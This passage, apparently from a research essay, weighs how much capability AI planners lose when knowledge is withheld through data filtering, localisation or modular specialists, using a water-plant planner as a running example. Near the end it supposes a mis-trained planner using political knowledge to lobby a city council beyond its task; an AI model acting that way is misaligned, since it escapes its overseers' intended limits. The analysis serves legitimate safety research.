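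*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) offers an explanation for the smaller exponents. A small model improves on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement on medicine has to come from medical text. In the same experiments, larger filtered models kept up their performance on retained subjects but fell further behind on the withheld one.

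The figure of 7,000 is approximate. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in step with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. Their smallest model therefore used about 1/900 as much compute as their largest. An estimate of 1/7,000 is lower than that, so it probably depends on extending the curve beyond the models they trained.

### Keeping a subject in one part of the model

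Shilov and colleagues reserved a removable part of a model for biology, using a method called gradient-based localisation. A gradient is the set of adjustments to the weights that would reduce the model's error on a piece of text. For text labelled as biology, the researchers calculated the gradient for all the weights but applied it only to the reserved part. For text clearly about something else, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. The model trained normally on text without a reliable label.

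The method tolerates some labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has become good at biology, training on an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that part, even though nothing confines the change to it.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. They converted each model's loss into the percentage of compute an ordinary model would have needed to match it. The table restates these percentages as slowdowns, where 1 means no change and a number below 1 means the model did better than the ordinary one.

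| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 1.05 | 1.6 | about 100 |
| Filter for biology only | 0.91 | 1.08 | 20–25 |
| Filter for biology and its neighbours | 0.87 | 3.0 | 20–25 |

Localisation was the only method that slowed the learning of general knowledge. Both filters improved it, because the models used the freed compute to learn about history, geography and culture. A localised model still trains on biology articles, but everything it learns from them, including ordinary grammar, stays in the part that is removed. The loss was larger in an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish. After the removal of Spanish, the localised model was about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

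The loss is clearer in neighbouring subjects. Removing only biology, which was 3.7% of the text, slowed learning of medicine, chemistry and earth science by a factor of 1.08, and localisation slowed it by a factor of 1.6. The broader filter slowed it by a factor of 3.0, but that filter withheld those subjects on purpose, so the slowdown isn't a side effect.

With the settings in the table, the localised model was poor at biology even when it kept its reserved part. It matched an ordinary model trained with only 15% of the compute. Comparing the versions with and without the reserved part will underestimate the loss from confinement, so the fair comparison is with a separately trained ordinary model.

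### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. On biology questions, the loss on the correct answer rose by 0.30 to 0.49, with no clear trend as the models got bigger. Loss on general text fell by 0.02 to 0.03, and loss on general exam questions changed by between −0.10 and +0.03.

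They also tested token filtering and their own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, their method adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents. The table shows the change in loss for the largest models, compared with a model trained on everything.

| Method | General text | General exam questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
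|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Glarou and Jaggi's method | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Under both kinds of filtering, models lost about a third as much in biology as in medicine. Token filtering caused larger losses in both subjects, in about the same proportion. Rathi and Radford's multiple-choice tests had shown only a slight drop in biology, perhaps because they didn't register falls in confidence that left the chosen answer unchanged. The ratio varies with the method, since models lost only a seventh as much in biology as in medicine under Glarou and Jaggi's own method.

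The loss in biology may have occurred because medical knowledge helps a model understand biology, in which case some loss is unavoidable. Or the filter may have removed a lot of biology along with the medicine, which a more accurate filter could avoid. The filter removed so much text, a fifth of the total, that the second explanation probably accounts for part of the loss. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each method and size, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

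One of Glarou and Jaggi's side experiments shows that a designer who checks only a model's average loss on general text can miss severe damage to one subject. An optimiser, which uses gradients to update a model, keeps running averages of past gradients. They normally kept separate averages for ordinary steps and for steps that suppress medicine. When they used the same averages for both in their smallest model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, which means that the model had become useless at biology. Yet its loss on general text barely differed between the two cases, at 0.01 below the unfiltered model's in one and 0.02 below in the other.

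In other fields, leaving out one subject may do less harm to what a model learns about the rest. Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from words. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of one such model, ESM3-open, left viral data out of its training. The model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins.

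### Subjects that teach general skills

Some subjects may teach skills that are useful in unrelated ones. Computer code is the usual candidate, because a program is a long chain of exact steps that depend on one another. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a mix of code and text reasoned better in ordinary language than models trained on text alone, though their models were small by current standards. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also refers to earlier work in which adding code helped make up for a shortage of other text. If these results hold for larger models, a planner for the water plant could lose more from missing code than from missing medicine.

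Removing a single programming language seems to have narrower effects. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) filtered out varying amounts of text about astronomy, text in Chinese and text containing Rust code. They recorded how well a model had to predict other text before it learned each subject. On average, filtering one subject shifted this point for the other two by no more than 0.03 nats of loss. This is weak evidence about removing all code, because each subject made up about half a percent of the training text or less, and a model without Rust can presumably learn general programming habits from other languages.

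A filter can also have effects that no list of subjects would predict. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports experiments on a very small model (11.5 million parameters) that had to learn a rare rule that a person's name should override the model's expectation of which pronoun is more common. Changing how often different pronouns appeared in the rest of the text made the model lose the rule, even though every example of it was still there. This was not visible in the overall loss. Similarly, if the water plant's designers removed ecology and kept every manual on pumps, the planner could still lose a rare rule about pumps because certain words or patterns had become more or less frequent elsewhere. Nobody can tell from one tiny model how often this would happen in a large one.

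### What a model learns from everything else

A model that isn't trained on a subject may still learn part of it from the rest of its training. Marosi and Antal measured how much, mainly with models that predict moves in chess games. Such a model trains by guessing each next move and adjusting its weights when it is wrong. The researchers left every game complete but ignored the model's errors in predicting replies to check. Check occurs in about 7% of positions and means that the king is under attack and the next move must deal with it. The model still received earlier replies to check as input when predicting later moves, but it was never trained to predict the replies themselves.

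To isolate this skill, Marosi and Antal compared models that were equally good at predicting all other moves. The model with 64 million parameters had not learned that it had to respond to check. When in check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had been safe, compared with 2% for a model trained on everything. But it had learned to choose among the legal replies almost as well as the fully trained model. When Marosi and Antal considered only those replies, its top choice matched the player's actual move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and an expected 30% for random choice.

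The model might have learned these preferences from the replies to check in its training games, so the researchers trained other models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models.

A harder test used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap roles, so that the legal move on one board is illegal on the other. The smallest model trained without check, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs. The largest, with 163 million, did so in 78%, and fully trained models did so in 93–97%. A model that ignored the position would score zero. So the models had learned much of the rule, but not all of it, from games in which it never applied.

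### Why the deficit widens as models improve

The confined chess models kept getting better at check as they improved at everything else, but the fully trained ones improved faster. Marosi and Antal describe this with a simple formula. Let f be the fraction of the skill's examples that the model trains on. At a given position, the odds that it respects the check are

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

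where odds(1) belongs to a fully trained model and odds(0) to one that never trained on the skill. Dividing by odds(1) gives the share of the full odds that remains:

odds(f) / odds(1) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

The quantity τ measures how much the rest of the training contributes, relative to the skill's own examples. Marosi and Antal found that it fell from about 0.15 in weak models to about 0.015 in strong ones. A weak model trained on none of the examples therefore has about 13% of the full odds, and a strong one has about 1.5%. With 30% of the examples, the figures are about 39% and 31%, so keeping even a minority of the examples mostly prevents the gap from widening as models get stronger.

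Once the researchers had measured both values of τ, the formula predicted the results for partly trained chess models without further adjustment. It also worked for 7-billion-parameter language models trained on 30% of the passages naming a country's capital. For several other skills, in areas such as the board game Othello and written chemical formulas, it made larger errors until the researchers fitted additional values.

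Designers choosing a boundary should consider that a wide filter removes both a subject and the neighbouring material from which a planner might have worked out part of it. In chess, much of the indirect help came from related positions, in which the king isn't in check but a careless move would expose it. When Marosi and Antal also removed the training on those positions, τ fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions lowered it by 19% or 33%, depending on the size of the group. In terms of the earlier estimate of average loss, a wide filter raises q, the share of problems that need outside knowledge, and lowers r, the share for which the planner can find a substitute.

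### How little data restores the skill

Marosi and Antal then let the confined models train on the missing examples. At their most advanced stage, the chess models needed 0.1–0.8% as much training text as a new model to reach a set level of skill. Counting the preparatory steps before the examples were returned, they needed 3–7.5% as much.

The confined models needed less text to learn the rule because their earlier training had prepared them for it in particular, not because they were readier to learn anything new. The researchers also taught the models a scrambled version of the rule, in which each correct reply stood for some other move. New models learned the true and scrambled rules equally fast, but the confined models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much text for the scrambled rule as for the true one.

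The better a language model is in general, the less text it needs to fill a gap in its training, and this held for facts too. Two models with 7 billion parameters were trained without examples of naming countries' capitals. When the examples returned at the last stage tested, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% as much text as a model starting from nothing. At the stage before, they needed 11% and 12%. At the three earliest stages, they never reached the required level during the test.

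Another 7-billion-parameter model had trained with 97% of its Rust documents removed. It predicted Rust's special terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It made up half the difference with 2.1% of the text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Its programs improved more slowly. At first, 18% of them compiled, meaning they were valid enough to run, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After further training on ordinary text, equal to 13% of what it had already read, 37% of its programs compiled, compared with 41% of the unfiltered model's.

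A model may be well prepared to learn a skill but show no trace of this until it trains on the missing examples. In written chemical formulas, matching digits mark where a ring of atoms opens and closes. A model that had never trained on closing a ring gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the examples were restored, the probability was 0.36. A planner that fails completely because a subject was left out of its training may therefore be very close to having the skill, but this doesn't help it while the subject is still withheld.

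### Hard problems that need the missing subject

The filtering experiments mostly test recall, short answers or the prediction of ordinary text. None tests a model on a hard problem in a subject it was trained on when the best solution depends on the subject left out. Finding the mussels in the water pipe would be such a problem, and so would the unit distance conjecture for a model trained without algebraic number theory.

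A failure of this kind would hardly change a model's score on ordinary exams. If one question in 200 depends on the withheld subject, and the confined model gets every such question wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues reported a margin of error of 0.4 points on each of their weapons scores, so a difference that small could easily look like chance.

The models are also too small to settle the question. The largest had about 7 billion parameters, and *Deep Ignorance* stopped training its models before they could compete with others of the same size. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered versions could have solved a difficult research problem.

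The chess models come closest to a test on a whole task, because responding to check is part of playing chess. Check arises in only 7% of positions, but about 91% of the games in the training data included at least one such position. In those positions, the 64-million-parameter model assigned less than half of its probability to legal moves. If it chose moves according to its probabilities, this weakness could ruin most of its games. A simple program that filters out illegal moves would remove nearly all of this handicap, because the model already chose among legal replies almost as well as the fully trained model did.

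## When does a system that knows only its field keep up with a general one?

Chess also provides the best-known case of a confined planner beating all its rivals. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned the game without seeing any human moves or anything from outside chess. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time. How far this result applies to other planners depends on what chess has that their fields lack.

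### Games with complete rules

AlphaZero begins with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The program uses these outputs to decide which lines of play to explore, then favours the moves it explored most. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the next search better, which produces better games to learn from.

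This loop uses no knowledge from outside chess and needs none, because the rules determine whether a move wins. A planner with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from outside facts. Expert advice might still save a real planner time, but in Go it turned out to be unnecessary. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, and after three days of training it beat that version by 100 games to none.

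Self-play also presents lessons in a useful order. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so crude mistakes decide the early games and subtler ones the later games. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every time and learn very little.

A system given complete rules won't necessarily learn everything that follows from them. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play and was far stronger than any human in normal games. Pelrine used an encircling tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo needed no knowledge from outside Go to counter the tactic, but its games against itself had given it too little practice with such positions.

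### Proteins, weather and proofs

Few fields have rules as simple as those of Go. The laws of physics determine how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein, but simulating the folding of a whole protein usually takes far too much computation. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, learned instead from the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured, and for many proteins its predictions were about as accurate as experimental measurements.

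GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model from 2023, learned in a similar way from 39 years of weather records. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using its own learned model for daily forecasts alongside its physics-based one.

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so developers can also generate their own training data. AlphaGeometry's developers (2024) generated 100 million artificial geometry problems and trained a language model from scratch on these alone. Paired with a program that draws deductions, the model solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the average for gold medallists. However, olympiad geometry is a small part of mathematics. The Riemann proof and the unit distance construction both came from general-purpose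 models, so neither is evidence that a prover trained only on mathematics would have done as well.

These fields all have either complete rules or a very large number of examples, and a computer can score an answer quickly by comparing it with a measured structure, the next day's weather or the rules of logic. The water plant has no complete rules and only a few summers of logs, and testing a plan takes another summer.

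The designers of these systems also built in knowledge from outside. AlphaFold receives related sequences from other organisms along with the target protein, because biologists had noticed that parts of a protein that touch each other tend to mutate together. GraphCast learned from weather records that the European Centre made by fitting a physics-based model to past observations, so its training data already reflected a good deal of physics. The systems needed no general theory of evolution or physics, because people who knew the theory had already decided what information would help.

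Giving a confined system relevant outside information as an input reduces what it loses, but its designers have to foresee what it will need. AlphaFold's designers included related sequences. The water plant's designers could likewise have included the lake's spawning calendar if they had thought that spawning mattered.

### Robots in kitchens

A household robot can rarely rely on such foresight. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, tested this with twelve simulated kitchen and dining tasks, such as serving water. They asked people what might go wrong at each step and collected 1,085 usable answers, including a broken glass and a tap without water. Each simulated action had a one in ten chance of running into one of these problems.

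Their own planner starts with a fixed domain model. Before each action, it queries GPT-3, an early large language model, about whether the action is suitable in the current situation. For example, if the robot is about to fill a dirty cup and GPT-3 answers no, the planner adds a rule that a cup must be clean before the robot fills it, and plans again. If it now finds no plan, it checks with GPT-3 whether other objects in the kitchen would do instead, and may learn that a bowl can also hold water. The table compares this planner with three of its competing planners.

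| What the planner can draw on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed domain model only | 44.3% |
| Domain model and facts about half of the objects | 55.1% |
| Domain model and common sense from GPT-3 | 67.8% |
| Common sense from GPT-3, without the domain model | 10.2% |

The fixed planner can't handle any of the situations, so it completes a task only when nothing goes wrong. For a task with eight actions, the formula for long projects gives a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of success, close to the measured figure. Facts about half of the objects produced nearly half of the improvement that GPT-3 did. But GPT-3 without the domain model did far worse than the fixed planner, because it left out essential steps and relied on objects that weren't in the kitchen.

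Ding and colleagues chose how often things went wrong and counted only situations that break the usual plan, so their experiment shows how much common sense helps when a planner needs it, but not how often a real robot would need it. Even with common sense, the best planner handled only 37% of the situations, partly because a robot with its skills could not fix a power cut, whatever it knew. A current language model would probably handle more.

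Newer experiments show which tasks need outside knowledge. *VLA^2* (2025) describes a robot system that looks up unfamiliar objects on the web. When its developers switched off web search and the stored results of earlier searches, average success over ten tasks fell from 76.2% to 65.2%. Nearly all of this drop came from two tasks involving Moutai, a brand of Chinese liquor, where success fell from 72% to 24% on one and from 88% to 36% on the other. Changes on the other eight tasks ranged from −8 to +6 points, so testing only those eight would have suggested that the robot hardly needed the web.

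That experiment withheld knowledge at run time. *π0.5* (2025) tests withholding it during training, using a model of the same name that controls two-armed wheeled robots. The full model learned from about 400 hours of data from these robots at work, from data on other kinds of robot, and from captions, questions and labelled pictures from the web. A version trained without the other robots' data was significantly worse at household tasks and at following instructions about particular objects.

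Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference to how well the model put away dishes and laundry in unfamiliar rooms. But the model became significantly worse at picking out kinds of object missing from its robot training and, in a separate test, at breaking an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" into steps. So data from a neighbouring field helped with almost everything, while more distant knowledge helped mainly with what was unfamiliar.

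Web knowledge may be more valuable than these results suggest. Each task had only ten trials, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed, and the model started from a network already trained on web pictures and text. But broad knowledge alone did not make up for a lack of experience with robots. When the developers let GPT-4 choose the steps, the robot did worse than with any other method they tried.

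### Specialists and general models in science

Science benchmarks seem at first to favour general models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. To answer each question, a model must draw a conclusion from laboratory evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, scored highest, at 54.9%.

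Han and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of differences in size, training or settings. All four specialists belong to one family, Intern, while the general group includes the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap could therefore exist even if specialisation had helped the Intern models.

Knowing a lot can also cause errors. In the median model, 21.5% of the classified errors occurred because the model gave a familiar explanation instead of relying on what the image showed. At the water plant, a planner that had read a lot about mussels might likewise blame them when its camera showed scale.

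Intern-S1-Pro, one of the four specialists in that comparison, is the generalist in another. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it with Biology-Instruction, a model that specialises in DNA, RNA and protein sequences and was trained on the same core biological data. Over 21 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and Biology-Instruction 39.24, though Biology-Instruction scored higher on four. Two protein tasks account for nearly half of the total difference, and without them the average lead falls from 13 points to about 8.

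Breadth is only one possible reason for that lead. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters, and its developers attribute the lead partly to its size. They had also rewritten the biological data as more fluent text. A fair test would compare it with a model of the same size trained only on the biological data.

Two leading general models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 10.2 and 12.0 on the same benchmark. The biology specialist scored far below Intern-S1-Pro but far above these general models, which had no comparable training on biological sequences. On these tasks, training on the field's own data seems to have mattered more than breadth or general ability.

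*Intern-S1-Pro* warns that mixing scientific and general data directly can cause negative transfer. Its developers reduced the conflict by putting different instructions before each kind of data, so that the model could treat them as separate contexts. They also cite earlier translation work in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as a model for two languages. A general model may match a specialist, but it may have to be much larger.

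### Most specialists started as generalists

A specialist sometimes outperforms general models. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* by Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), the task is to reproduce an unseen graph from a scientific paper within an hour, using a fraction of one graphics chip. The researchers trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent, on 242 such tasks from machine learning. On 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 60% of cases, according to an automated judge, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

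Faraday is a specialist, but it can draw on knowledge from outside its field. Falck and colleagues built it from Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model, and gave it internet access. It also directs GPT-5.5, which writes code for it and may be nearly two hundred times its size. Faraday's success is evidence that extra training can teach a small model to manage research better than a large one does, but it doesn't show how Faraday would have done without general knowledge.

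Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that developers typically make a model for one field by fine-tuning a general one, and that the most competent systems in any field are also competent in most others. Fine-tuning adds skill in the chosen field and usually leaves much of the earlier knowledge in place. A medical model made this way has also been trained on text about unrelated subjects, such as politics and persuasion.

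General models may differ less from one another than their reputations suggest. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, studied commercial programs that send each question to whichever language model seems most suitable. If some models were much better at mathematics and others at office work, such a program should easily beat a random choice. None of the six they tested outperformed a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. They conclude that language models specialise too weakly for routing to exploit. But the models they highlight are general-purpose, so the result is better evidence of how alike generalists are than of how a specialist would perform.

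### Language models trained on one field only

To measure what a planner loses by learning only its own field, researchers would have to train one network on the field's data alone and an identical network on the same data plus everything else. The experiments that filter one subject out of the training data come close to this design, but they remove only a small part of the general data, while confining a planner to its field would remove almost all of it.

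ConfliBERT, a model that classifies reports of political violence, comes closer to that extreme. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune* (Meher, 2026) describes it as trained from scratch on texts about armed conflict. Meher compared it with ModernBERT, a general model trained on 2 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on about 170,000 labelled attacks. On attacks from later years, ConfliBERT scored 79.34% and ModernBERT 75.46%.

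The two models were almost equally good at recognising bombings and kidnappings. Meher attributes most of the gap to three rare categories, including hijackings, but these make up only 1.7% of the labels, so missing them could not by itself have lowered the score by four points. The general model may also have applied the rare labels to ordinary attacks, because fine-tuning gave examples of the rarest category 136 times as much weight as examples of the most common one.

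The narrower model won, but not because it had little knowledge of the world. It was trained on news reports and policy documents, which are full of information about governments, places, weapons and people. Safety researchers who want a planner without a model of human behaviour would not train it on those texts. The two networks also differ in design, so their training texts may not explain the whole gap in performance.

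*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower example. It takes the word "monotropic" from a theory of autism, in which a person's attention flows deeply into a few interests, and applies it to language models that developers deliberately restrict to one field. The paper's demonstration model, Mini-Enedina, has 37.5 million parameters and learned only Timoshenko beam analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a beam bends and shears under load. All of its outputs had a valid structure, and its perplexity was 1.08, which means it was about as certain of each next token as if it were choosing between 1.08 equally likely options.

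These figures show that a small model can learn to produce text of this kind very reliably. They include no comparison of Mini-Enedina with the same network after broader training, so they can't show whether narrow training helped, hurt or made no difference. The field is also closed, in that the model's training examples came from physics programs that already solve the problem, and an engineer could use one of them directly.

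Leitão Filho and colleagues also propose that, for a fixed capacity, a model that concentrates on a few fields will outperform one that covers many, and that its lead will grow with the number of fields it leaves out. They state that this assumes the fields are sufficiently independent. Anyone who finds the argument from isotropy convincing will reject that assumption, because according to that argument fields are not independent. The measurements on language models suggest that fields are partly independent, since removing medicine lowered the models' performance only a little in distant subjects and much more in biology.

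### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues show that narrow training can fail even when its examples contain all the information a task requires. They used an artificial task based on parity, meaning whether the number of ones in a set of binary digits is odd or even. Each input has 64 digits and four switches. Each switch refers to four of the digits, and the network has to discover which. The right answer is the parity of a switch's four digits when only that switch is on, and the parity of all sixteen digits the switches refer to when all four are on.

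Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple skills and the combined sixteen-digit skill, 27 learned the combined skill, most of them within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined skill alone had learned it after 2 billion examples.

Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess gives the network no signal that it is close. A network that has found fifteen of the sixteen digits still predicts the answer no better than chance, since the last digit can flip it. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen digits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the broadly trained networks first learned the four small parities in one layer, then combined the results in the next.

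The narrow networks had examples that fully determined the rule, so in principle they could have learned it with enough training. In practice, they learned too slowly to acquire the skill. Unlike the missing mussels, this problem didn't come from a missing fact. Even in a closed domain, a planner may fail because its training started with the hard cases. AlphaZero avoids this problem because self-play starts with easy games.

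The four simple skills in the outside training that helped were the exact components of the hard one, and there is no reason to think that a thousand unrelated skills would have helped in the same way. Designers of a water-plant planner might therefore avoid this loss by including simple exercises in hydraulics, without adding ecology or politics. But in a real field, nobody has a complete list of the simple skills that a hard one depends on. Some of them, such as ordinary counting or keeping track of objects, may come from text that a strict filter would remove.

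Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear how often real tasks behave like this. They add that in many areas developers can train good specialists on a single field, and give self-driving cars as an example of a system that doesn't need training on a broad collection of text.

The researchers also tried a compromise, training a broad network and then cutting it down. They removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, and retrained the rest on Python code. This took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch to predict code equally well. If the approach works more widely, designers could use breadth to teach a system a skill and then discard most of that breadth.

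But making a model smaller doesn't necessarily remove its knowledge of other subjects. In the parity networks, different skills often relied on overlapping parts, and after the researchers had cut a network down to one skill, brief retraining could sometimes restore another. Extra training that pushed unneeded connections towards zero prevented this in the example they examined closely. They didn't test whether the Python model had lost its knowledge of other subjects. Removing its parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least useful for Python, which suggests that the knowledge of Python had no clear location in the network.

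Michaud and colleagues end with the open question of what makes general models capable. If general models rely on a great many separate skills, engineers should be able to copy the ones they need into a strong, narrow system. If they rely on a single method of reasoning that works in every field, it may be much harder to build a narrow system that is as good as a general one.

### The dispute over specialisation

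Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues favour specialised systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even human intelligence is specialised. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program plays far better. On this view, people think their intelligence is general because they rarely notice the tasks they can't do.

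Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argued that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Of Hassabis's three conditions, data matters most for confined designs, because a planner may have an excellent general method of learning, but its designers have withheld some of what it would learn from.

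Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning can require an impossible amount of computation when a system has to be ready for any environment. A specialist that considers only certain goals and actions can avoid much of this work, as the planners that ignored irrelevant objects did. But they most value the ability to learn new tasks quickly, and they expect this to require generic knowledge, which a system would gain by training on large amounts of unlabelled data. A system could acquire that knowledge and then specialise in proteins. Their argument therefore supports the adapted generalists that developers already build, but gives little support to a planner that never had generic knowledge.

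In a 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researcher Richard Ngo noted that systems far from general had solved several problems that once seemed to require a very general intelligence: chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding. He expected the same to happen with theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

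To support this, Ngo imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. Ngo claimed that this species would be better at science than humans. If so, being well adapted to a field can make up for a large lack of general intelligence. Ngo conceded that the thought experiment was strange and might not change many minds.

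Yudkowsky answered that the problems on Ngo's list were of different kinds. An AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis long before AI became powerful enough to threaten the world. Yudkowsky considered it much harder to design tiny machines that protein-built factories could make, and thought it no coincidence that this harder problem was also the one that could change the course of history. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could name a restricted set of questions that was useful enough to save the world yet safe to train a system to answer.

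An AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, as both of them thought possible, but it was a general-purpose model, not a confined planner. Ngo's prediction didn't require confinement, because by "far from general" Ngo meant good at a limited range of tasks, and Ngo expected training on internet text, books and code to contribute to advanced AI.

The successes on Ngo's list also share the advantage that made AlphaZero possible, which is that their results can be checked. The games have a winner, and thousands of proteins have measured structures to compare with the predictions. A proof in Lean can be checked in a similar way. A design for a molecular machine has no check as easy and complete, because someone eventually has to build the machine and see whether it works. That leaves more room for a cause missing from the model to affect the result, as at the water plant.

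## Can the missing knowledge be supplied without giving it to the planner?

The planner at the water plant could manage without knowing ecology if someone told it about the mussels in time. Its designers could put ecology into a separate system and connect the two, or they could let the planner send questions to an ecologist. Either way, the planner has to receive the right fact when it is needed, without receiving much else.

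### Joining specialists together

Drexler set out a detailed plan for the separate systems in 2015. It assumes that developers already have an AI that can build better AIs and that they can't tell what such a system knows by inspecting it. The developers then build specialists in four steps.

1. **Distil a learner.** The developers have the AI produce the most compact system it can that still learns well. They test this system only after it has studied suitable lessons, so it doesn't need to contain the lessons beforehand. Vocabulary, for example, takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the compact system should leave it out.
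2. **Meter what it learns.** Copies of the learner first study general learning skills. Each copy then studies one field, from material that the developers have checked. A second round of distillation can trim a specialist to what its field requires and remove its ability to learn anything more.
3. **Reset it between tasks.** A specialist normally keeps nothing from one task to the next. In a looser version, the developers keep useful results, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a compact standard form.
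4. **Join the specialists.** They exchange information only through fixed interfaces, in forms such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

Drexler's main example is a system for engineering design. One component discusses requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns them into a formal physical description. Others generate designs, test them in simulation and store the best in a catalogue. Because separate components talk to the user, the engineering components need no knowledge of people.

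At the water plant, a hydraulics specialist could work with an ecology specialist in this way. The combined system would include knowledge of mussels, but it might still miss them. If the designers of the interface listed only silt and scale as possible deposits, the ecology specialist could not report anything else. A free-text interface would allow a report of mussels, along with much that the designers wanted to keep out. Some component also has to choose which specialist receives the problem. Drexler treats dividing up a task as a speciality of its own, and a component that sends a hydraulics problem to an ecology specialist needs some knowledge of both fields.

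Drexler also warns that a system may infer knowledge nobody taught it. The limits of inference are sometimes clear, but can be extremely hard to judge if the training material includes informal knowledge about the world. For instance, a planner could learn a good deal about human habits from the water plant's demand records, which show when people in the city wake up, when they go on holiday and perhaps when a popular television programme ends.

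Safe specialists can also form a dangerous system, just as a company can do things none of its employees could do alone. Drexler therefore says that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves. He sees no sharp line between designing a circuit and planning a strategy, because both involve choosing means to an end. Even a system that follows the plan exactly could carry unacceptable risks.

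### Restricting the task instead

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still keep to a narrow task. In his main example, machine translation, knowing chemistry and mathematics helps a system translate a chemistry textbook, and knowing history or molecular biology helps it translate other texts. The system still only translates, because its developers trained and selected it for that. Drexler expects the best division of knowledge among components to have soft boundaries, chosen to improve performance rather than to limit what any component can do.

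Translation is an unusually easy case for teaching a system everything and restricting only its job, because a translator has little use for a plan that affects the outside world. The same approach would spare the water-plant planner any loss of capability from missing knowledge, but it would be riskier. A planner told to reduce shutdowns might find that the most effective step was to persuade the city council to pay for a new reservoir. If its training had failed to keep it to its intended task, it could use its knowledge of politics to carry out that plan. A planner without that knowledge would be less able to do so, even if its training had failed in the same way.

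Drexler accepts that nobody knows how many tasks resemble translation in this respect. Broad knowledge should be harmless in a system that drives cars or designs a city's transport, but it could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation with no limits on its pursuit of profit.

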